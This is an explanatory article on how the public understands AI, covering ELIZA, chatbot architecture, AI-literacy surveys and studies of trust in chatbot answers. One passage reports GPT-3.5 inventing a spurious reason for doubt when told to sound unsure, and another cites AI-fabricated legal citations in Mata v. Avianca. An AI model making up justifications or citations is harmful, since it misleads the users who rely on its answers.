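# Public understanding of AI and education as a defence against misleading narratives

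## The idea that explaining AI protects people from being misled

Public understanding of artificial intelligence (AI) means what people without technical training believe about how AI systems work, what they can do and where they fail. People form these beliefs by using the systems and by hearing about them from the news, advertising, fiction and one another. Wrong beliefs do practical harm because people act on them when they decide whether to trust a chatbot's medical answer, which career to train for or which laws to support.

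One common proposal is to teach AI literacy, which is knowledge of how AI systems work, what they can and cannot do, and how to judge their output. Proponents hope that people who know how the technology works and where it came from are harder to mislead. Researchers measure AI literacy by testing people or by asking them to rate themselves, and the two methods can give different results.

### Hype and dismissal

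A misleading narrative is a widely repeated account of AI that gives people wrong beliefs about its abilities or effects. It can overstate or understate them.

Hype overstates what a system can do or how soon it will do it. An early example involved ELIZA, a program from the mid-1960s that held typed conversations by rearranging the user's own sentences. According to *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a set of University of St Andrews lecture notes on the program's author, people believed that ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand ordinary speech and writing. Weizenbaum explained at length that it had not.

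Dismissal understates what AI can do, often by treating one true fact about it as a full description. For example, people often call the language models inside chatbots "just autocomplete". In *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the psychologist Zhicheng Lin accepts that these models predict text but objects to the conclusion many people draw, that a text predictor cannot do anything demanding.

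Several such slogans began as careful arguments. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad critique of the size of language models, the sources of their training data and the harms of synthetic text. The claim that models stitch words together without reference to meaning was only one part. When people repeat the phrase without the critique, it becomes a folk theory, an informal explanation of how a technology works that people use to decide how to treat it. The term does not imply that the speaker is uneducated. Lin finds folk theories among researchers and policymakers too, and points to publishers' rules on disclosure and citation which state that language models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". The rules treat this large and disputed question as settled.

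The opposite error often starts with anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Because a chatbot writes fluently and in the first person, some users infer that it has a mind with stable beliefs and goals.

### How a chatbot is built

The core of a chatbot is a large language model (LLM). Developers first train it on a very large collection of text. The model receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers then train the model to follow instructions by showing it examples of instructions with good responses. They also use people's preferences between rival answers as a reward signal, a method called reinforcement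 learning from human feedback. This further training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Finally, a company builds a product around the model. It writes standing instructions, sets a rule for picking each token from the probabilities, adds safety filters, and may connect a search engine, databases, other software and a store of notes about the user. The product can run some of the model's output as a command, such as a search query, and put the results into the model's next input.

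"Just autocomplete" is a fair description of the first stage and of each later step, since the model inside a finished product still predicts one token after another, but it leaves out the effect of everything around the prediction. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, an early system that linked a language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Another system, PaperQA2, finds scientific papers and combines their contents. On questions about the research literature, it reached 85.2% precision, against 73.8% for PhD-level experts who had full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions. A person who knew only that language models predict text would have had no reason to expect either result.

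The difference between the model and the product also causes confusion about memory. The model's weights stay fixed during ordinary use, so it does not learn from a conversation in the way many users imagine. But the company may keep logs or a profile, and the product may insert parts of them into later conversations. So "It remembers nothing about me" can be true of the model but false of the product.

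### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

The idea that explaining a program makes it less impressive is much older than LLMs. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), put it at the start of the paper that introduced ELIZA. Weizenbaum (1966) wrote that programs can dazzle even experienced observers, but once someone explains a program's workings in plain language, "its magic crumbles away" and only a collection of understandable procedures remains. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the shelf for curios. Weizenbaum stated that the paper's purpose was to change opinions of ELIZA in this way.

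Weizenbaum's explanation of ELIZA was simple enough to protect people from being misled. The program scanned each typed sentence from left to right for keywords. Each keyword had templates for splitting the sentence into parts, and each template had rules for building a reply. For "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA matched the pattern "any words, *you*, any words, *me*", discarded the opening, put "hate" into a stock phrase and printed "What makes you think I hate you". Keywords were ranked, with "everybody" above "I", so when a user complained that everybody laughed at them, ELIZA asked who in particular. If it found no keyword, it printed a remark without content or returned to something the user had typed earlier. The largest keyword dictionary Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 words.

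Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can plausibly act as if he knows almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a purpose in asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the speaker, who then credits the other party with background knowledge, insight and reasoning.

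The 1966 paper offers little evidence about education. It does not compare people who had read an explanation of ELIZA with people who had not. Weizenbaum reported that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he did not say how many or what anyone had told them. He saw "a certain danger" in how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, and he called for experiments, partly to find out what people come to believe about a machine from talking to it when they know from the start that it is a machine.

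Weizenbaum later described people in roughly that position in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Berry and Ciston, two members of a project that studies ELIZA's history, quote the passages in *Weizenbaum's secretary* (2024). He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program and "how unequivocally they anthropomorphized it". His secretary had watched him work on it for months and, he wrote, surely knew that it was merely a computer program. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that very short exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He had already told the story in 1967, when he also noted that she knew she was talking to a machine.

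This story does not prove that knowledge is no protection, although readers often take it that way. The secretary knew that ELIZA was a program, but nothing in the passages shows that Weizenbaum had explained to her how it worked, which is the kind of explanation the 1966 claim was about. She may also have wanted privacy without believing that ELIZA understood her, just as people want privacy when they write in a diary. Berry and Ciston at first speculated that the women in Weizenbaum's accounts might be composites, but later added that they were fairly certain of the secretary's name.

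Knowing a great deal about therapy did not stop some psychiatrists from overrating ELIZA's imitation of it. In a 1972 interview, which Berry and Ciston also quote, Weizenbaum recalled psychiatrists who were "instant converts" and urged him to develop the program for psychiatric use.

Weizenbaum still put much of the blame on ignorance. In a passage from his 1976 book, quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, a study of his work and its relevance to ChatGPT, he wrote that most people do not understand computers "to even the slightest degree" and that, unless they are very sceptical, they can explain a computer's feats only by analogy with their own thinking. If he was right, better explanations should help. But he had little faith in schools to provide them. In *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (Ben-Aaron, 1985), an interview for MIT's student newspaper, he said that what schools taught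 about computers was either wrong or something a reasonably educated person could learn in a few weeks. He wanted schools to teach pupils to command their own language first.

The 1966 argument has another weakness, which matters more now than it did then. Explaining ELIZA led people to the right verdict because the program was just a small set of rules, and anyone who had read them could see what it would never be able to do. No programmer wrote down the patterns in an LLM's weights, and a person can describe next-token prediction perfectly well without being able to say whether a given model will solve a given problem. Someone who hears the explanation and decides the model is only a curiosity has gone from believing the hype to dismissing the model. Computer scientists call a related habit the AI effect, in which people think a task requires intelligence until a machine does it, and then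 decide that it never did.

### From a lesson to better judgement

For education to work as a defence, four things have to be true:

1. The lesson changes what people know.
2. The knowledge changes how they judge claims about AI, or answers from it.
3. Their judgement becomes more accurate and not merely more suspicious.
4. The gain lasts, and carries over to claims and systems that the lesson did not cover.

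Explaining AI protects people only if they learn from the explanation and then apply it to new claims. A quiz at the end of a course can test whether they learned something, but not whether they will judge the next news story or chatbot answer any better. Assuming that they will is a version of what scholars of science communication call the deficit model, the belief that supplying missing knowledge corrects mistaken views. Users of the chatbot ELIZA give some reason for caution, since they treated it as a confidant even though they knew it was a machine.

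It is easy to mistake suspicion of AI for accuracy in judging its answers. Over-reliance means accepting an AI answer that is wrong. Lin mentions the American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, which exposed legal citations that an AI system had made up. Under-reliance means rejecting an AI answer that is right. It attracts less attention because nobody sees the good advice that a person ignored. It may have affected the results of a 2024 trial that Lin also describes. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own beat the conventional group by 16 points. The scores alone do not show whether the physicians rejected good suggestions or never got them out of the model. In a later trial, physicians and the AI first assessed each case separately,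 and the AI then synthesised the two assessments. The physicians' accuracy rose to between 82 and 85%, compared with 75% for conventional resources.

Discernment is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, or true claims from false ones. Response bias is a general tendency to accept or reject items, whether or not they are true. The two need to be measured separately. Suppose, for example, that a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a user decides which to accept.

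| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 72 (90%) | 14 (70%) | 22 |
| After a lesson that only adds suspicion | 56 (70%) | 10 (50%) | 34 |
| After a lesson that improves discernment | 72 (90%) | 6 (30%) | 14 |

Both lessons reduce over-reliance, so both would look successful in an experiment that used only wrong answers. But the suspicious user now rejects 24 right answers instead of 8, and makes more mistakes overall than before the lesson. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, a simple measure of discernment, is still 20 percentage points after this lesson, while the other lesson widens it to 60. The same reasoning applies to narratives about AI. People taught to disbelieve every impressive claim will reject accurate reports of what AI has done as well as hype. A fair test therefore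 has to include both true and false claims.

The last requirement is hard to meet because the technology keeps changing. Someone who had mastered ELIZA's keywords and templates would learn nothing from them about how an LLM works. Facts about LLMs can also go out of date. Lin cites a warning by the academic publisher SAGE that some models may have learned only from data up to a certain year, so their knowledge may be incomplete. The warning is sound for a model working alone, but access to search results improved GPT-4's factual accuracy on FreshQA, a test that includes questions about recent events, by between 32.6 and 49.0%. Someone who kept applying the rule about training dates to a chatbot with a search engine would reject correct answers.

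## What people know about AI and what they think they know

Almost every adult in the United States has heard of AI, and about half use chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 randomly recruited adults, conducted between 17 and 23 February 2026. Of these, 48% had heard or read a lot about AI, 48% a little and 3% nothing at all. For chatbots, the figures were 44%, 43% and 13%. About half (49%) said they used chatbots, and about a quarter of all adults used one every day.

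Awareness has grown quickly. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, 26% had heard a lot about AI. Pew removed a short definition of AI from the question in 2026, but this probably does not explain the rise, because the figure had already reached 47% with the older wording in June 2025.

Pew also asked people to name, in a few words, the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, 6% generative AI or LLMs, 3% search engines, and less than 0.5% driverless cars. This variety makes surveys about "AI" in general harder to interpret, because someone who pictures ChatGPT and someone who pictures a science-fiction robot can answer the same question differently without disagreeing about any real system.

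### Scores on true-or-false tests

Researchers on the National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by Rutgers University, ask people whether they understand AI and then test them. In the latest wave, they surveyed 5,154 US adults online between 5 July and 1 August 2026. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents then judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48% right on average. Among daily AI users, 82% said they understood the basics, and the average score was 49%. The sample is weaker than Pew's because a market research company supplied the respondents without random selection, although the researchers set quotas and reweighted the results to match the population.

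The difference between 59% and 48% does not measure overconfidence, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of statements, and nobody has established what score counts as understanding the basics. The IT company Conclusion made a similar comparison in *The Netherlands fails the AI language test* (2026). In that study, 1,000 Dutch citizens averaged 5.1 out of 10 on a test of 20 statements, while more than two-thirds described themselves as having at least a basic level of proficiency. The company concluded that the self-assessments did not match reality, but a score of 5.1 might well be a basic level.

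Comparing daily users with everyone else is more informative, because it uses the same two groups for both measures. Daily users are 27% of the American sample, so the published averages imply that the other respondents scored just under 48% and that about half of them said they understood the basics. Daily users were therefore about 30 percentage points more likely to say they understood AI, but scored only one or two points higher.

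Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers research, concluded that "use appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". That may be right, but people who already feel confident with technology may also be more likely to start using AI, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations. The earlier results do not settle the question either. The share of people who said they understood the basics rose from 50% in late 2024 to 59% in 2026, but the knowledge scores are not comparable because the researchers tested people on eight statements in 2024 and 12 in 2026.

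The meaning of the 48% average depends on whether respondents could answer "not sure". If they had to choose between "accurate" and "inaccurate", someone who guessed on every statement would average 50%, and someone who knew a few answers and guessed the rest would do better. An average of 48% would then mean that people held enough false beliefs to cancel out whatever they knew. If respondents could also answer "not sure", the same average could come from people who knew nearly half the answers and chose "not sure" for the rest. Rutgers' summary of the 2026 results does not include the answer format.

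Rutgers RAD Collaboratory's *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S* describes a late 2024 survey in which nearly 4,800 people classified eight statements, with "not sure" as an option. The researchers sorted respondents into three groups by the number of correct answers. The table compares their results with the average results expected from two kinds of pure guessing.

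| | Low knowledge (0–2 correct) | Medium knowledge (3–4 correct) | High knowledge (5–8 correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual respondents | 27% | 51% | 23% |
| Coin flip between "accurate" and "inaccurate" | 14% | 49% | 36% |
| Random choice among all three answers | 47% | 44% | 9% |

Respondents scored lower than they would have, on average, by flipping coins. "Not sure" earned no marks, which put people who admitted they didn't know at a disadvantage to those who guessed. The low score therefore doesn't show that Americans' beliefs about AI are wrong more often than right.

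The scoring also favoured people who tended to disbelieve statements, whether or not they could tell true from false. Three of the eight statements were true and five were false, so a person who called every statement inaccurate would have got five right and joined the high-knowledge group, while a person who called every statement accurate would have got three.

Test designers can fix both problems. If half the statements are true and half are false, people who believe everything or nothing gain no advantage. Deducting a mark for each wrong answer means that guessing gains nothing on average. On a 12-statement test, someone who knows six answers and says "not sure" to the rest would score six, while someone who flips a coin every time would average zero. If only correct answers counted, both would average six.

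### What a chatbot does when someone asks it a question

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults about how AI works. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post that analyses their published data, gives the answers to a question about what an AI system is actually doing when it responds to a prompt:

- 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database".
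- 28% chose "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned".
- 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses.
- 6% thought that a person in the background writes each answer.

The post counts only the answer about guessing words as correct, so 72% of people got the question wrong. Regular users did no better than the public as a whole, with 27% choosing the answer about guessing words and 44% choosing the database.

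The script and hidden-human answers are plainly wrong, but the database answer is harder to mark. By the time of the poll, leading chatbots could search the web, so a user who had seen one list the websites it found had good reason to say that it looks things up. The answer is still wrong as Searchlight worded it, because the model composes its reply even when it has search results, and there is usually no stored "exact answer" to retrieve. But that judgement depends heavily on the word "exact". A person who knows about web search and a person who imagines that ChatGPT is a giant encyclopaedia could both choose this option and be marked wrong.

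Everyday use also makes the database answer attractive. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports that 68% of 500 US LLM users surveyed in January 2025 had used the models to find facts quickly, as they would use a search engine.

The officially correct answer is also flawed, because "guessing" suggests that the system is often wrong. People who have seen a chatbot answer many questions correctly may avoid that option, while people who think chatbots are useless may pick it. Someone who dismisses LLMs as "just autocomplete" would get full marks, even if they were badly wrong about what the systems can do.

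The four shares add up to 100%, so Searchlight apparently did not offer a "don't know" option. Many respondents may never have thought about the question, since 42% of the sample had never used a chatbot. Random guessing would have given each answer about 25%, and the correct one received only 28%. The answers as a whole were far from random, but the 28% could include many lucky guesses. Letting people say they are unsure can change the results a great deal. When YouGov asked Americans what "LLM" stood for, 34% answered correctly and 48% said they were not sure.

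Surveys can also ask people to explain in their own words. *AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers* (2026) describes a survey of 132 teachers, most of whom gave vague answers about how ChatGPT works, such as that it produces text according to instructions. Only 21.5% described it as searching the internet or a database. The samples are too different to compare this figure directly with Searchlight's 45%, but the vague answers suggest that many people have no particular theory of how a chatbot works until a survey gives them four to choose from. The researchers classed every description of searching as a misconception, but ChatGPT can search the internet, so their marking has the same problem as the Searchlight question.

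The blog post argues that people who think chatbots look up answers in a database are likely to trust them too much. Searchlight's question cannot show this, because someone can be wrong about how a chatbot works and still know that it makes mistakes. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 and found that 74.4% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it is definitive. If this sample and Searchlight's represent the same public, at least 46% of adults would fail Searchlight's question but agree that a definitive answer might be wrong.

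Some people agree with almost any statement in a survey, which may have inflated the 74.4%. But 67.6% disagreed that AI never makes things up if it is connected to the internet, which a habit of agreeing cannot explain. People were less sure about prompts. 51% disagreed that a well-written prompt will always get the truth from an AI, while 18% agreed and 31% took neither side.

Survey questions that use technical terms can miss this kind of practical knowledge. In the Searchlight poll, 51% correctly identified AI "hallucinating" as making things up, while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. The blog post concludes that the other half of the public does not know that AI can make things up. But in the survey by Eom and colleagues, only 40% said they knew what AI "hallucinating" meant, far fewer than knew that a definitive answer could be wrong. Many people therefore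 seem to know that AI can be wrong even though they don't know this term.

A better version of the Searchlight question would name a product, say whether web search was switched on, and include a "not sure" option. It would also ask separately whether the chatbot searched for anything, how it produced the words of its reply, and whether searching guarantees a correct reply. The last question matters most for someone deciding whether to trust an answer.

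### Why self-ratings and test scores diverge

People's ratings of their own AI literacy are a poor guide to their test scores. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that measured both in the same people. The combined correlation was 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156), where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, so other questionnaires might predict test scores somewhat better.

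The largest of the three is also one of the better sources of data from outside the United States. In it, 2,131 German-speaking adults took a 12-question test called AICOS-S, and their median score was 8. Scores correlated at 0.59 with another test of AI knowledge but at only 0.05 with self-ratings. The first correlation suggests that AICOS-S does measure AI knowledge, so a bad test is unlikely to explain the weak link with self-ratings. Verí warns that the 0.05 does not fit the significance level published with it, so the exact figure may be wrong. The median also does not show that German speakers know more than Americans, because the two groups answered different questions.

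One reason for the gap is that self-ratings and tests often cover different things. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave both to 288 practising and trainee teachers in Taiwan in February 2025. In the self-rating, teachers said how far they agreed with statements such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks". In the test, they had to say which of four classroom tasks suited a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's word choices more varied. The correct answer was brainstorming new designs for video game characters. A teacher could honestly agree with the statement and still get the question wrong. The researchers wrote both sets of items to fit the same four areas of AI literacy, but the correlations between self-rated and tested areas ranged only from 0.07 to 0.24.

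People also have no common standard for rating themselves, so their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In Germany, bidt's *Knowledge about AI* reports that more than 90% of residents aged 14 and over say they have at least some knowledge of AI. In Rainie's survey of American users, only 16% called themselves extremely or very skilled with LLMs. Experience may not make people much better at judging their own knowledge. Daily users learn which requests tend to work, but they can keep getting useful answers from a chatbot without discovering that they misunderstand how it works.

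Researchers sometimes subtract test scores from self-ratings to find out who is overconfident. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which analyses Canadian adults' judgements of their own performance on a general skills assessment, avoids this method because the subtraction alone can create a pattern. If everyone rated themselves at 60 out of 100 regardless of what they knew, a person who scored 30 would look overconfident by 30 points and a person who scored 90 would look underconfident by 30. The same caution applies to the groups of overestimating and underestimating teachers that Zhang and colleagues identified, since some people will fall into each group whenever two measures are only weakly related.

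Tests have practical value that self-ratings lack, though how much depends on the questions. Verí describes a 20-question test of knowledge about generative AI. Scores on it predicted people's performance on tasks with an AI system better than their ratings of their own ChatGPT skills did. Questions set in realistic situations may be more useful still. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) compares general knowledge quizzes with a test for trainees preparing for jobs that involve AI. The quizzes mostly required trainees to remember and understand facts, while the job-based test required them to work out why an AI system had gone wrong or what to do about it. Scores on the job-based test correlated well with performance in a practical competition.

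## How people judge an AI's abilities from using it

Most people judge what a chatbot can do from how it handles everyday questions, such as ones about a recipe or a tax form, rather than from systematic tests. Many also compare it with themselves. In Rainie's survey of American LLM users, 49% said the models they used were smarter than they were, and more than half of those said "a lot smarter". Ranking people by how smart they seem is crude but often useful, because someone who can do difficult things in a subject can nearly always do the easy ones. An LLM may fail at easy tasks even in subjects where it can do difficult ones.

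### Expecting the next answer from the last one

When people see an AI answer one question, they may change their minds about whether it could answer another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these changes the human generalization function. It takes two questions and the AI's answer to one of them, and gives the person's estimate of how likely the AI is to get the other right.

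To measure it, the researchers took 16,347 questions from two standard LLM tests, covering 79 tasks in subjects such as law, chemistry and logic. Each online respondent saw 15 pairs of questions. For each pair, the respondent estimated how likely an LLM was to answer one question correctly, saw how an LLM had answered the other, and then revised or kept the estimate. The survey did not name the LLM, so the estimates reflect what people expect of LLMs in general.

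Most people did not change their estimates when shown randomly chosen pairs. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and showed respondents more of those. They collected 18,972 examples. Because the sample favours pairs that change minds, it can be used to study when people generalise, but not how often they do so in everyday use.

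People generalised in fairly consistent ways. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, BERT rated the first as more likely to have done so 81% of the time. A simpler method, based only on whether the LLM's answer was right, did this 60% of the time, so the content of the questions matters a good deal. Some respondents explained their reasoning, and one thought that the LLM "has a database of regular and already answered questions", much like the most popular answer in the Searchlight poll. A mistaken idea of how a chatbot works can therefore influence what people expect it to get right.

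People changed their minds more often after an AI's mistakes than after its successes. BERT, applied to 10,000 random pairs, predicted an average 46% chance that a person would revise an estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

Seeing a chatbot answer one question can reasonably change how likely a user thinks it is to get another right. Suppose a user thinks a new chatbot is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. A strong chatbot would get 90% of questions right, and a weak one 30%. The user plans to ask the new chatbot questions A and B.

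| What the user has seen | Chance that the chatbot is strong | Expected chance that it gets B right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 60% |
| A right answer to A | 75% | 75% |
| A wrong answer to A | 12.5% | 37.5% |

These numbers can be worked out from a group of 100 such chatbots, 50 strong and 50 weak. On question A, 45 of the strong ones and 15 of the weak ones answer correctly, so a chatbot that gets A right has a 45 in 60, or 75%, chance of being strong. Its chance of getting B right is then 75% of 90% plus 25% of 30%, which also happens to be 75%. The same calculation gives 37.5% after a wrong answer. The wrong answer changes the estimate more because the user expected a right one. Something similar may explain why Vafa and colleagues' respondents reacted more often to mistakes, although the 46% and 32% describe how often people changed their estimates, not by how much.

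The user's arithmetic is correct, but the user assumes that a chatbot that is good at A is also likely to be good at B. If this chatbot's success on A is unrelated to its success on B, the chance of a right answer to B is still 60%, and the user is overconfident in expecting 75%.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether this kind of inference works better for judging people than for judging LLMs. Respondents saw answers to high-school chemistry and logic questions, knowing that some came from people and some from AI, but not which. When they were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if a person had given it. The accuracy of the human answers rose with respondents' confidence, while the pattern for LLMs was less clear. Since respondents did not know who had answered, they presumably reasoned the same way about both, and this reasoning worked better for people.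 The human answers came from only 15 people and covered two kinds of question, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The researchers also give examples of the inference failing for Llama-2, a model from 2023. It worked out an economic quantity correctly and then got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It kept track of players swapping positions in a football match but failed on an almost identical problem. Both times, people who saw the model answer the first question correctly became more confident that it would get the other one right. Today's best models would not have trouble with these questions, but they still make mistakes, and a user who expects them to make the same mistakes as a person will look for errors in the wrong places.

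The same habit can lead people to dismiss an LLM. BERT predicted that people who saw an LLM fail a basic question about colour would often lower their estimate of its chances on a complex chemistry question, while a right answer to the colour question would make little difference. This is sensible with a person, since someone who fails the easy question is unlikely to manage the hard one. But an LLM can fail the first and still answer the second, so a user may give up on a system that could have helped because of one silly mistake.

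Users' overconfidence can make a better model produce worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose that users ask 100 questions on each topic they trust a model with. The first model's user sees that it can only do arithmetic and gets 100 right answers out of 100. The second model's user assumes that it can do all three topics and gets 200 right answers out of 300. Accuracy is 67% rather than 100%, even though the second model is at least as good on every question. Whether the second user is worse off depends on how much harm wrong answers do, because that user also gets twice as many right answers.

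The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models by comparing each model's answers with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold. For users willing to rely on a model when they think it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569, and Alpaca matched them worst, scoring 0.466. For users who insist on 99% confidence, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4, at 0.392 to 0.379. This gap is much smaller than GPT-4's lead among the first group, and GPT-4 was still ahead for users who required 90% confidence. The result is some evidence that people can trust a capable model too much when mistakes are very serious, but it doesn't show that better models are generally worse for their users.

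### Long and confident answers

Users also judge an answer by how it reads, especially when they know little about the subject. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied 301 Americans to test how well this works. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions with one model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

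The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, they measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the letter it chose from A to D. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Chatbots do not normally display these numbers, so the participants had to rely on the text.

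In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, participants gave the right answer a higher rating about 59 to 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The models' own probabilities ranked the right answer higher in 75 to 78% of pairs. The models therefore contained information that could have helped people spot wrong answers, but the explanations did not convey it.

Participants also overestimated the accuracy of the answers. With GPT-3.5, their estimates differed from its actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average. People who expected to do well on a topic themselves were no better at judging the model's answers to it. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50 to 63% right. The same level of trust would be less mistaken on easier questions. The models' low accuracy does not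 explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the measure of that ability does not depend on how many answers are right.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers told the models to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. Participants trusted short explanations more than bare answers, and long explanations more still, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated the right answer higher in 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% with bare answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

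People make the same mistake with human writing. Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which readers found longer peer reviews more persuasive even though the extra length added no information. Length is a somewhat useful clue when a person is writing, because a detailed explanation takes effort and usually some knowledge, but an LLM can produce a detailed explanation for almost any answer. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. It defended that answer confidently when told to sound sure, but when told to sound unsure, it invented a reason for doubt, saying the carts might not be moving in the same direction.

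These experiments tested length and expressions of certainty, but not fluency, since all the explanations were fluent. Lin also cites user studies in which human-like features in a chatbot's interface changed how accurate or risky people thought it was. In Rainie's survey, 57% of respondents said that the main LLM they used seemed to act confidently.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound more confident than the model's probabilities justify. People tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training on human preferences may teach models to write them. A model also generates its explanation after its answer, so the most likely continuation may be text that supports that answer. The researchers did not test either idea.

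The researchers tested a possible remedy. From the responses they had already collected, they selected those in which the wording happened to match the model's probability, so that "I am not sure" went with low probabilities and "I am sure" with high ones. For these responses, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that part of the problem is how chatbots word their answers, and that changing the wording could help users without teaching them how LLMs work.

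Wording that matched the model's probabilities helped participants judge its answers, but it did not make their own final answers more accurate, because most did not know the subject well enough to correct a doubtful answer. In the multiple-choice experiments, they answered after seeing the model's answer and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Outside an experiment, doubt is more useful because the user can look for another source.

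### Seeing a mind in a chatbot

Conversation can also lead people to believe that an AI has thoughts or feelings, as it did with ELIZA. For *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 US adults about ChatGPT in July 2023. They found that 67% saw at least some possibility that it was conscious, meaning that it could have subjective experiences such as feelings and sensations.

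The headline of Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* overstates this result. The sample represented American adults by age and gender, not ChatGPT users. The 67% also included everyone who chose a number above 1 on a scale from 1 to 100, where 1 meant that ChatGPT clearly had no conscious experiences. Most people were therefore unwilling to rule consciousness out, which is much weaker than believing in it. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports a later survey of 410 US adults using the same scale, in which 57% chose a number above 1 but the median answer was only 6.

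More frequent users of ChatGPT gave higher ratings in the 2023 survey. Colombatto said in Imprint's *Tool or conscious entity?* that the researchers had expected the opposite, because frequent users might come to see ChatGPT as a tool.

This correlation does not show that using ChatGPT makes people think it is conscious. People who already suspect that it has a mind may enjoy talking to it and so use it more. A third factor, such as loneliness, may also affect both, since a lonely person may talk to a chatbot more and be readier to see feelings in it. Jacobs's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, found that loneliness predicted how far people attributed feelings to LLMs, but that this relationship depended on their earlier exposure to LLMs. Loneliness did not predict whether people thought that LLMs could plan or act.

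In the later survey, from July and August 2024, the link with chatbot use disappeared. Colombatto and colleagues analysed three kinds of use together: chatbots such as ChatGPT, digital assistants such as Siri, and social AI such as Replika, which offers companionship. For each step up an eight-step scale of social AI use, people rated ChatGPT's consciousness 4.5 points higher on average. For chatbot use the difference was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. If people who often use ChatGPT also tend to use companion apps, a survey that covers only ChatGPT use could show a link that is really a link with companion app use.

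In *Digital Companionship* (2025), users of the companion app Replika rated their chatbot higher on personhood (3.53 on average) than ChatGPT users rated theirs (2.30). Replika may encourage users to see it as a person, but people who want a companion may also be more willing to see a chatbot that way.

Experiments provide better evidence that exposure has some effect. QOSHE's *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026), a column about research by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, describes four experiments with LLMs including ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude. After a brief demonstration or conversation, people tended to attribute more mind to the chatbot. Reading selected examples sometimes had a larger effect than talking to it. The column suggests this was because many participants asked plain factual questions, as they would with a search engine, while the examples included humour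 and creative writing. So the effect of use probably depends on what people use a chatbot for. Because the exposure lasted only a few minutes, the experiments also cannot show what happens over months.

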